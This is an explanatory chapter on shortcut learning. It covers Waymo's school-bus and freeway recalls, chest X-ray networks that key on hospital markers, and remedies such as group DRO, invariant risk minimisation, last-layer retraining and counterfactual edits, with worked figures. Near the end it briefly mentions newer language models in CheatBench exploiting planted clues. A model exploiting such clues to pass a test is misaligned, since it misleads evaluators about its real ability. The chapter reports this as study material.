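Waymo's record on public roads shows how a trained policy handles events that no researcher selected. The record is fairly well documented because American law requires Waymo to report safety defects. Since December 2025 the company has filed at least five reports, two about closed freeway lanes and the others about school buses, flooded roads and police officers' hand signals.

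### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side, and wait until the bus retracts the arm. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and drove on too soon. This is the first event listed in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). A media report of an incident in Atlanta on the same date led NHTSA to open an investigation in October, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

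The largest documented group of cases comes from Austin, Texas, where cameras on school buses film passing cars. On 5 November Waymo assured the school district that software updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November in a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's assurance. In one, the car passed a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when children ride the buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo refused, saying its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers.

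The five late violations are weaker evidence against the update than the district thought. Waymo installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars involved may still have been running the old software.

On 10 December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. A software recall is mostly a legal filing, and Waymo had already updated every car. The company also worked with the district to record the buses' lights in various conditions. But the violations continued, and by mid-January Austin had counted about two dozen. That was roughly five more in eight weeks, compared with 1.5 per week previously, so the update may have helped, although the eight weeks included school holidays.

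Waymo told NHTSA that the problem involved features that keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the path. The November update stopped the software from giving this priority over staying stopped.

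Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who questioned Waymo's generated simulations, doubts this explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or slows down. When it does stop and then drive on, it generally isn't moving out of the bus's way.

An event on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

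The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents. It is also investigating a 25 March incident in which a Waymo car passed a school bus, and cases in which Waymo cars drove past lowered railway barriers and the wrong way on a university campus, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had been adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The problem therefore persisted, but it may have become less frequent, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before the update was complete, and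 NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. The agency has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations for passing school buses since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But not every violation leads to a citation. When Waymo filed its recall report, it knew of 12 citations related to the fault, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations.

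### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had a similar problem on freeways. The table combines the events listed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later ones reported by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*:

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April (one car), 19 April (five) | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
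| 18 May (seven cars) | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and updated their software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents involving closed lanes | Stopped freeway driving and recalled all 4,488 vehicles |

Waymo said that in the spring events some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, while others gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The June update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, but by the autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again.

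On 5 November three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into an active construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. For now, the remedy in Waymo's latest freeway recall is to keep the cars off freeways.

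The 13 spring events happened on only three days. When seven cars run the same software, a gap in what it can handle may affect all seven on the same night. Those seven events are closer to one observation than to seven when estimating a failure rate. Road workers who see one car drive into a closed lane are also likely to see others follow.

Waymo's recall in May was for another unusual situation, in which its software had failed to stop cars from driving into flooded roads (Transport Topics, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*).

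### A good average with weak spots

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers. The most detailed comparisons are peer-reviewed papers by the company's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2023) covered 7.1 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million and compared Waymo's crashes with human rates based on police reports and state mileage data. According to a summary by Human Progress, the 2025 paper found 92 per cent fewer crashes involving pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

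In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, published an independent study with broadly similar results. The institute found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The reduction in crashes of all kinds was 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Differences in which crashes get reported to the police may explain some of this variation.

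Waymo's own headline figure is higher, at 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. None of these results establishes how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths, because by Kalra and Paddock's calculation even Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are too few.

A low crash rate is compatible with repeated failure on one kind of event, because the overall rate is an average:

R = Σ f(k) · r(k)

Here f(k) is how often events of kind k occur, and r(k) is the chance of a crash when one does. If f(k) is small, r(k) can be high without affecting R much. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, five of them at stopped school buses. A driverless fleet with five times as many crashes at school buses would have 25 there. If it had 80 per cent fewer crashes everywhere else, it would have 199 elsewhere and 224 in total, which is 78 per cent fewer than the human drivers.

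Waymo's case is more extreme, because a violation without a collision does not count as a crash. The company reported no collisions in any of the school-bus or freeway events covered by its recalls, so those events added nothing to its crash rate. The absence of collisions is only mildly reassuring, because by the rule of three, two dozen violations without a collision are compatible with a collision in as many as one in eight, even if the violations were independent.

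In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The collision does not appear to have involved a school bus.

Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, not just on average. If a company's cars can't meet this standard around school buses, he thinks it should keep them away from school buses by excluding that situation from their operational design domain, the conditions in which the company intends the cars to work. Waymo has now excluded freeways, but it refused to exclude Austin's school runs.

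The choice between these standards partly depends on who bears the risk. Cars that are safer on average reduce the total number of injuries, but if they handle some situations badly, the remaining danger is concentrated on particular people, such as children getting on a bus. An operator can often avoid the conflict by withdrawing its cars only from those situations. This puts passengers at more risk if they then travel with less careful human drivers, but in Austin the withdrawal would have lasted only about eight hours each school day.

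Koopman also compares Waymo with human drivers in Austin. He divides Waymo's 24 violations by its local fleet of about 200 cars to get 12 per cent, and puts the human figure at around 1 per cent. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a robotaxi may be on the road for most of the day and a private car for an hour or so. A fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board reviewed information about how often people pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report gives no rates.

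Koopman also makes a more telling comparison, with people ticketed for the same offence. According to the school district's police, about 98 per cent of those ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not receive a second ticket. Waymo's cars all run the same software, so its fleet is in effect one driver, and it kept committing the offence after Waymo was told about it.

### Shortcut, priority or human error

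Koopman suspects the problem comes from how the software learns. The school-bus violations appeared suddenly in autumn 2025, and he speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. He had predicted that such systems would handle ordinary driving better but would be hard to correct in rare cases. He also points out that earlier versions of the software drove most of Waymo's miles, so those miles are weak evidence about the current version.

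Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger networks, but says it avoids a pure end-to-end design. A separate program checks proposed paths and is meant to enforce traffic laws. If it was already running in autumn 2025, it failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. It may have lacked a suitable rule about stop arms, or relied on the same mistaken reading of the scene.

The recall report supports part of Koopman's argument. Waymo changed how its cars predict other road users' behaviour, and a feature that had caused no trouble before began to send cars past school buses. Miles driven before September were therefore little evidence of how the new version would behave around a school bus. But any complex program could fail this way. In 1993, when programmers wrote nearly all software by hand, Littlewood and Strigini were already warning about the effects of bad repairs.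 So repeated failures after a fix are weak evidence that end-to-end learning is to blame.

At least three explanations remain possible, and each would need a different remedy:

- The network may have learned a shortcut. It might recognise a closed lane by some typical arrangement of cones and signs, for example, and miss closures that look different. A policy trained on recordings might also move off when other vehicles do, much as in the copycat problem. The remedy would be different training data.
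- The software may recognise the situation but rank its priorities wrongly. Waymo's account of the school buses is of this kind, as is one of its two explanations for the freeway events. Engineers could change the ranking without teaching the network anything new about buses.
- A person may have made the mistake, as on 12 January. The remedy would then be better training for remote workers, or a rule that the car must stay put unless it can confirm the answer itself.

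More than one explanation may apply, even to a single event. On 12 January the worker's answer was wrong, but the car queried the worker only because its software had not determined whether the bus's signals were active. The bus had its lights flashing and two stop arms extended in clear daylight.

Waymo, which has access to the software, can distinguish between these explanations by replaying an event in simulation and changing one thing at a time, such as the bus's lights, the spacing of the cones or the remote worker's answer. Outsiders have only videos and the company's own summaries. The public record therefore shows that the cars repeatedly failed in the same kinds of situation, but not whether they lacked a robust concept of a stopped school bus.

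### X-rays that give away the hospital

Researchers have better access to medical image readers than to driverless cars. They can train the networks themselves, alter the images and test the networks on patients from other hospitals. A new hospital is a natural out-of-distribution test because its scanners, staff habits and patients differ, but pneumonia is the same disease there. Many incidental features change at once, so testers don't have to guess which cue a network relies on.

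In 2018 Zech and others carried out such a test with chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional network to detect pneumonia on the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They measured its performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

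On new images from NIH and Mount Sinai together, the network's AUC was 0.931. In Indiana it was 0.815.

Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent at NIH. Zech and others found that a network could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time. One visible clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right, which varied between hospitals.

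A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would already do well. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the others came from NIH. Counting ties as half right, the rule's AUC is

0.91 × 0.80 + ½ × (0.91 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

The first term covers pairs that the rule ranks correctly, in which the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. The second covers pairs in which both images are from the same hospital, so the rule can't tell them apart.

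This cue is useless within a single hospital. The same network scored only about 0.8 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.73 on those from NIH. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than on either of its training hospitals separately. The network had learned something about pneumonia that carried over to a new hospital, but the combined test made it look much better than it was.

Zech and others confirmed the cause by changing the mix of training images, a planted-cue experiment with a cue that already existed in the data. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose on images from the two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

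### COVID-19 and beer

Developers rushing to build networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays made a more extreme version of the same mistake. Many took their positive images from one collection and their negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections indicated the diagnosis perfectly.

In 2021 DeGrave and others reproduced this way of training. Their networks had an AUC of over 0.99 on new images from the same collections, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. Choosing two collections from the same region of Spain did not remove the gap. To find out what the networks were using, the researchers mapped which parts of each image influenced the answer and trained a second network to change images so that they would look positive or negative. The lungs mattered, but so did text and markers at the edges of the image and the position of the patient's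 shoulders.

A score well above chance does not show that an image contains relevant medical information. In 2024 Hill and others trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis to predict which patients avoided beer and which avoided refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. It is implausible that drinking beer leaves a trace in the knee, but the networks could use signs of the patient's sex, the clinic and the X-ray equipment, all of which may be associated with what people in the study ate and drank. Hill and others found that preprocessing the images was not enough to remove these signs.

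The beer network's AUC happens to equal that of Zech and others' pneumonia network at NIH. The tasks are too different for the scores to be meaningfully compared, but the match shows why an AUC of this size is not enough on its own to announce that a network has found a new sign of disease.

### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

Testing a network at a new hospital exposes only the cues that differ there. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and others described a cue that doesn't differ between hospitals, the chest drain, which is a tube doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. They examined a network that detected the condition in chest X-rays. Most of the positive images showed patients who already had a drain, and the network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain but only 0.77 for cases without.

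A drain is visible at any hospital that treats the condition, so a network that relied on drains could pass a test in another city. It would still be least useful for undiagnosed patients, who need it most. The researchers found the problem by looking separately at patients with and without drains, which required someone to think of drains first. Similarly, in the beer example, any link that depended on a particular clinic would break at a new hospital, but a link between sex and beer drinking might well hold.

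Accuracy can also drop at a new hospital because the patients are at an earlier stage of the disease, or because the doctors define pneumonia differently when they write the reports that researchers use as the correct answers. In Zech and others' study, only about 1 per cent of the roughly 3,800 Indiana images were positive. With fewer than 40 cases, the true AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.89. The experiment that varied how common pneumonia was at each hospital is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the drop in accuracy.

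General-purpose models that accept both text and images need a different test, because the medical exam questions used to assess them contain written clues as well as a picture. In 2025 Gu and others at Microsoft stress-tested several leading models, including GPT-5, on such questions. When the researchers removed the images, the models still answered many questions correctly, including some that should have been impossible without the picture. Small changes, such as reordering the answer options, could change a model's choice. When the researchers replaced the image with one that made a different option correct, accuracy fell sharply.

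A correct answer without the picture may come from sound medical reasoning about the patient's age and symptoms, so it isn't necessarily a shortcut. But if a model can answer without the picture, its examination score doesn't measure how well it reads images. Replacing the image tests this more directly, because the written clues stay the same and only a model that uses the picture will change its answer correctly.

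## Do the remedies work?

Oakden-Rayner and others exposed the chest-drain shortcut by scoring patients with and without a drain separately. Most research on remedies starts the same way, because an average can hide a shortcut almost completely. Suppose a cue points to the right answer in 95 per cent of cases. A network that relies on it gets 99 per cent of those cases right and 20 per cent of the rest. Its average accuracy is

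0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 95%

Worst-group accuracy, here 20 per cent, is the accuracy on the group of cases the system handles worst. Researchers usually group cases by their combination of right answer and cue. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each kind of bird on each kind of background. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

### Training for the worst group

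The most direct remedy is to change what training minimises. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The method's name is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In practice, the program keeps an importance weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and updates the network on the weighted total.

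If training gives equal weight to the examples where the cue agrees with the correct answer and those where it conflicts, the cue loses its early advantage, as it does under domain randomisation. But every training example needs a group label, so someone must already have identified the cue and marked where it occurs.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, on celebrity portraits (CelebA) and on pairs of sentences (MultiNLI). For the portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender. For the sentence pairs, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other, and the cue was a word such as "never".

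| Data set | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, usual settings, worst group | Group DRO, stopped early, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97% | 60% | 77% | 86% |
| CelebA | 95% | 41% | 41% | 88% |
| MultiNLI | 83% | 66% | 66% | 78% |

With the usual settings, the method did almost nothing on two of the three data sets. The networks had fitted nearly every training example, including the exceptions, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero, which left nothing to minimise. Stopping early prevented this memorising but did not help by itself. Ordinary training stopped early scored 7 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds. The gains came with a drop of one to four points in average accuracy, as one would expect when a network gives up a cue that is usually right.

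### Looking for what stays the same

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, tried to do without naming the cue. Their example is a network that recognises cows by green pasture. If 80 per cent of cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 per cent in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. Researchers normally shuffle such collections together, which destroys this information. Arjovsky and colleagues keep them apart as separate "environments" and look for a rule that is equally right in all of them. The practical version minimises

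Σ over environments e of [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where Φ is the network's score, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope measures whether the loss in that environment would fall if one multiplied every score by a number slightly above or below 1. If it would, the network is too confident or too cautious there.

The experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to separate low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were flipped, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75 per cent of the time. Colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and 10 per cent in the test. For a rule based on colour, the best score is ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4 in the first environment and ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 in the second, so no single score is best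 in both and the penalty remains. For a rule based on shape, the best score is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 in both.

With ordinary training, a network scored 87 per cent on the training environments and 17 per cent on the test. With invariant risk minimisation, it scored 71 per cent on the training environments and 67 per cent on the test. A network trained on greyscale digits scored 73 per cent on the test, so removing colour would have worked better for anyone who knew that colour was the problem.

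The method has not proved dependable. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes a similar set of coloured digits on which the original code did no better than ordinary training, while removing the colour worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports further failures on variants of the original task, most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that the method finds the stable rule covers only linear models and may require about as many environments as the data have dimensions.

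Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the method's four inventors, then ran the field's best-known test, reported in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven data sets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing each algorithm's settings. Ordinary training, carefully implemented, matched the state of the art on all seven data sets. They concluded that earlier comparisons had been inconsistent, and that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings without using the test data.

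This doesn't contradict the gains from group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues specified during training which cue would fail and then tested that same failure, whereas the algorithms in DomainBed had to handle a new kind of data without information about how it would differ.

### Retraining the last layer

Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment suggested that networks often keep the core feature and stop using it only near the output. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned a similar finding into a cheap remedy:

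1. Train a network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.
4. Fit a new last layer to that set by logistic regression, with a penalty that drops features it doesn't need.

The method needs group labels only for the small set, and the retraining takes minutes. The worst-group results were close to those of group DRO, which needs labels for everything:

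| Data set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75% | 91% | 93% |
| CelebA | 47% | 89% | 88% |
| MultiNLI | 66% | 78% | 75% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 56% | 70% | 70% |

Retraining only the last layer works because the frozen layers already represent the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. It scored 38 per cent on the worst group, but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but background features outweighed the bird features in its predictions on the original images.

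Retraining the last layer fails when the core feature doesn't reach that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and they got better worst-group results by using features from every layer. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves found that the core feature was hard to recover when a simple digit always revealed the label of a complicated photograph.

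Another approach is to remove the cue and leave the last layer unchanged. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper by Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's activity as a longer list of features. Few features are active at once, so each tends to stand for one thing. The researchers measured how closely each feature's activity followed the presence of the cue in some labelled pictures. They set the 1 per cent of features that followed it most closely to zero, then converted the result back into a form the original classifier could use.

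In one test, a network had to spot malignant skin tumours. A coloured bandage appeared in half the benign pictures but only 0.5 per cent of the malignant ones. With 25 labelled pictures per group, muting raised the worst-group accuracy of ResNet-50 from 34 to 75 per cent, while fitting a new last layer to the same pictures lowered it to 21 per cent. With 200 pictures per group, the two methods were about equal, at 75 and 73 per cent. Muting worked nearly as well when only benign pictures had labels, which matters in medicine because malignant tumours with bandages are hard to find.

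The results depended on the network. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older design, muting raised worst-group accuracy from 20 per cent to at most 51, while retraining on balanced groups raised it to 72. The test sets had only 100 pictures per group, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Editing the examples

If the world supplies too few cows on beaches, one can make some. An edited or counterfactual example changes one thing about a real example and keeps the label, so that the cue no longer predicts it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, automate the choice of what to change. Their program finds the regions of a picture whose removal pushes the network towards a wrong answer, such as a swan's head, and fills them with something neutral. The network then trains on both versions:

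L = L(original picture, label) + λ · L(edited picture, label)

With CLIP, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and by 18 points on ImageNet-R, a set of unusual renderings of the same objects. The method needs no group labels. It makes the network rely on more cues, which helps if the neglected ones are reliable, but it cannot separate reliable cues, such as a swan's head, from spurious ones, such as a watermark.

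Counterfactual knowledge distillation does make that distinction, with the help of a teacher, ideally a human expert. A generator alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer. If the teacher sees that the true class hasn't changed, the network must have reacted to a spurious cue, and the method adds the altered picture to the training set with its original label.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared this method with group DRO, last-layer retraining and two others under deliberately harsh conditions. Most of their data sets had 800 training pictures, with eight in each of the smallest groups, and the cue matched the class 98 per cent of the time. The follicle pictures were more plentiful and came with a natural, weaker link. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

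| Task | Spurious cue | Uncorrected | Group DRO | New last layer | Counterfactual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 2% | 50% | 5% | 88% |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 7% | 5% | 34% | 51% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 38% | 39% | 36% | 52% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour tint of the hospital's images | 9% | 54% | 23% | 46% |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size | 48% | 67% | 71% | 67% |

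Counterfactual examples had the best average across groups in six of nine comparisons, but the comparisons somewhat favoured them. The "expert" was a network trained on balanced data, which was not available to the other methods, and Bender had helped to invent the counterfactual method. Delzer and Bender also fitted the new last layer to pictures the network had already memorised, instead of fresh ones as Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, and applied group DRO to networks that were already trained instead of using it from the start. In a second version of the cancer task, where the tint was misleading for only one class, counterfactual examples lowered worst-group accuracy from 42 to 36 per cent.

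Choosing settings was the more basic problem, because the smallest groups had only two validation pictures each. A bad version could pass by luck, and one odd picture could make a good version fail. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each answer. This worked when the cue was background brightness. It failed when the cue was gender, as the program often sorted the portraits by background colour instead. In some of the tissue images, it picked out a black bar that nobody had deliberately added.

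### When one fix strengthens another shortcut

Real data usually contain several shortcuts. In 2023 Li and others reported that suppressing one can make a network lean harder on another, and named the effect after the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains when this happens. In a simple linear model, every feature votes with a certain strength, and the answer is right if

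core + cues that agree with the label − cues that conflict with it > 0

Training a network to ignore one spurious cue can make it fail on images it used to classify correctly. Suppose the network adds up the strengths of its cues, counting misleading ones as negative, and is right when the total is positive. The core feature has strength 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2. For a bird on the wrong background with the usual watermark, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, so the network is right. Once the network is trained to ignore the watermark, which had been offsetting the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the network is wrong. When both cues mislead, the same training raises the total from −3 to −1, so the worst case never gets worse, even though particular groups do.

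Alavi confirmed this with photographs of birds that carried both cues, a background and a watermark. Training on swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, and training on altered watermarks lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9 to 86.2 per cent. Yet worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5 per cent to 93.4 with swapped backgrounds, 85.8 with altered watermarks and 98.2 with both. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted cues, correcting four of them cut accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. A network can therefore pass a test that checks only the corrected cue and still do worse on another group of cases.

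Bad edits are a further danger. If a program swaps the background and accidentally changes the bird, the old label is now wrong, and training on it teaches the network to distrust the bird. In the linear model, the share of bad edits has to stay below

(p − q) / (2p − 1)

where p is how often the core feature is right and q is how often the remaining cues, taken together, are. With p at 95 per cent and one uncorrected cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is 5.6 per cent. With no cue left uncorrected, q is 50 per cent and the limit rises to 50. Deep networks degraded more gradually, but when Alavi had corrected only the background, 5 per cent of bad edits still cut worst-group accuracy from 93 to 63 per cent.

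Alavi's procedure therefore checks a sample of every kind of edit before training on it. The results depended heavily on how the edits were made. In the table, "exact" edits come from the known ingredients of each data set, and "generated" edits come from an image-editing model that followed suggestions based on the network's mistakes. UrbanCars shows cars with two cues, the background and a nearby object.

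| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74% | 86% | 92% | 94% | 80% |
| UrbanCars | 20% | 81% | 87% | 94% | 72% |
| CelebA | 45% | 88% | 90% | none available | 43% |

The program used just the mistakes to identify the background, the watermark and, in the portraits, gender as possible shortcuts. But only 14 to 43 per cent of the generated background edits that passed the automatic check actually changed the kind of background.

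### Do scale and variety solve the problem?

Many engineers would skip these remedies and train a larger model on more varied data. Some evidence supports that approach. CLIP's results came close to people's in Burgert and colleagues' tests, and the strongest language models' results on school mathematics problems barely change when the names and wording do.

Pretrained models still take shortcuts. Every network in Sagawa and colleagues' tests was pretrained on ImageNet or a large body of text, yet ordinary training on the task left worst-group accuracy between 41 and 66 per cent. Kirichenko and colleagues' ImageNet network recognised 92 per cent of objects on a black background and 86 per cent on a randomly chosen one, so the background still influenced it. Alavi found the Whac-a-Mole pattern in CLIP too. Among language models, the small Llama 3.2 relied on the capital-letter cue, and the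 newer models in CheatBench exploited more of the planted clues than older ones.

None of these comparisons changes size alone, so we can't tell from them how much size contributes. They do suggest that pretraining helps partly by supplying core features. On a pretrained network, Alavi closed most of the gap by retraining only the last layer, reaching 95.7 per cent on the worst group. On a network trained from scratch, the same step reached 19 per cent, against about 71 per cent for retraining the whole network. The tasks differed, so the size of the contrast is only a rough guide, but the network trained from scratch had apparently never learned to represent cats and dogs well enough.

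The rest comes from exceptions to the cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 38 per cent when no birds had the unusual background, 74 per cent when 5 per cent of them did, and 92 per cent when half did. When the background was removed from the test images, all three networks did about equally well. Pretraining had already taught them to recognise the bird, and the new training data determined whether they relied on it.

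Variety in training therefore helps to the extent that it stops the cue from predicting the correct behavior. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels did this, and adversarial training in Go did it only partly. Collecting a million robot recordings did not, because models could still infer the task from the scene.

### What every remedy needs

Some methods train without information about the cue but still use it to choose their settings. Just Train Twice trains a network, assumes that the examples it gets wrong are the exceptions, and gives them more weight in a second round. It reaches 87 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds without group labels in the training data, but its designers chose its settings with a validation set that had them. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually every method in this literature uses group labels in this way.

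Alavi notes that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ on which feature will stay reliable. In the stars-and-moons task, for instance, no calculation on the training pictures alone could show whether the network should go by shape or position.

The remedies all need information from outside, and they differ mainly in the form it takes. Group DRO needs a group label on every example, while last-layer retraining needs only a few dozen or a few hundred balanced examples. Invariant risk minimisation needs data from settings where the cue's reliability varies, and counterfactual training needs a judge who can tell whether an edit changed the feature that should determine the label. When someone can name the cue, or can find or make cases where it fails, worst-group accuracy often rises by 20 points or more. When nobody suspects the cue and it never fails in the data,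 as with a coin that is always at the end of the level, these methods lack the information they need.
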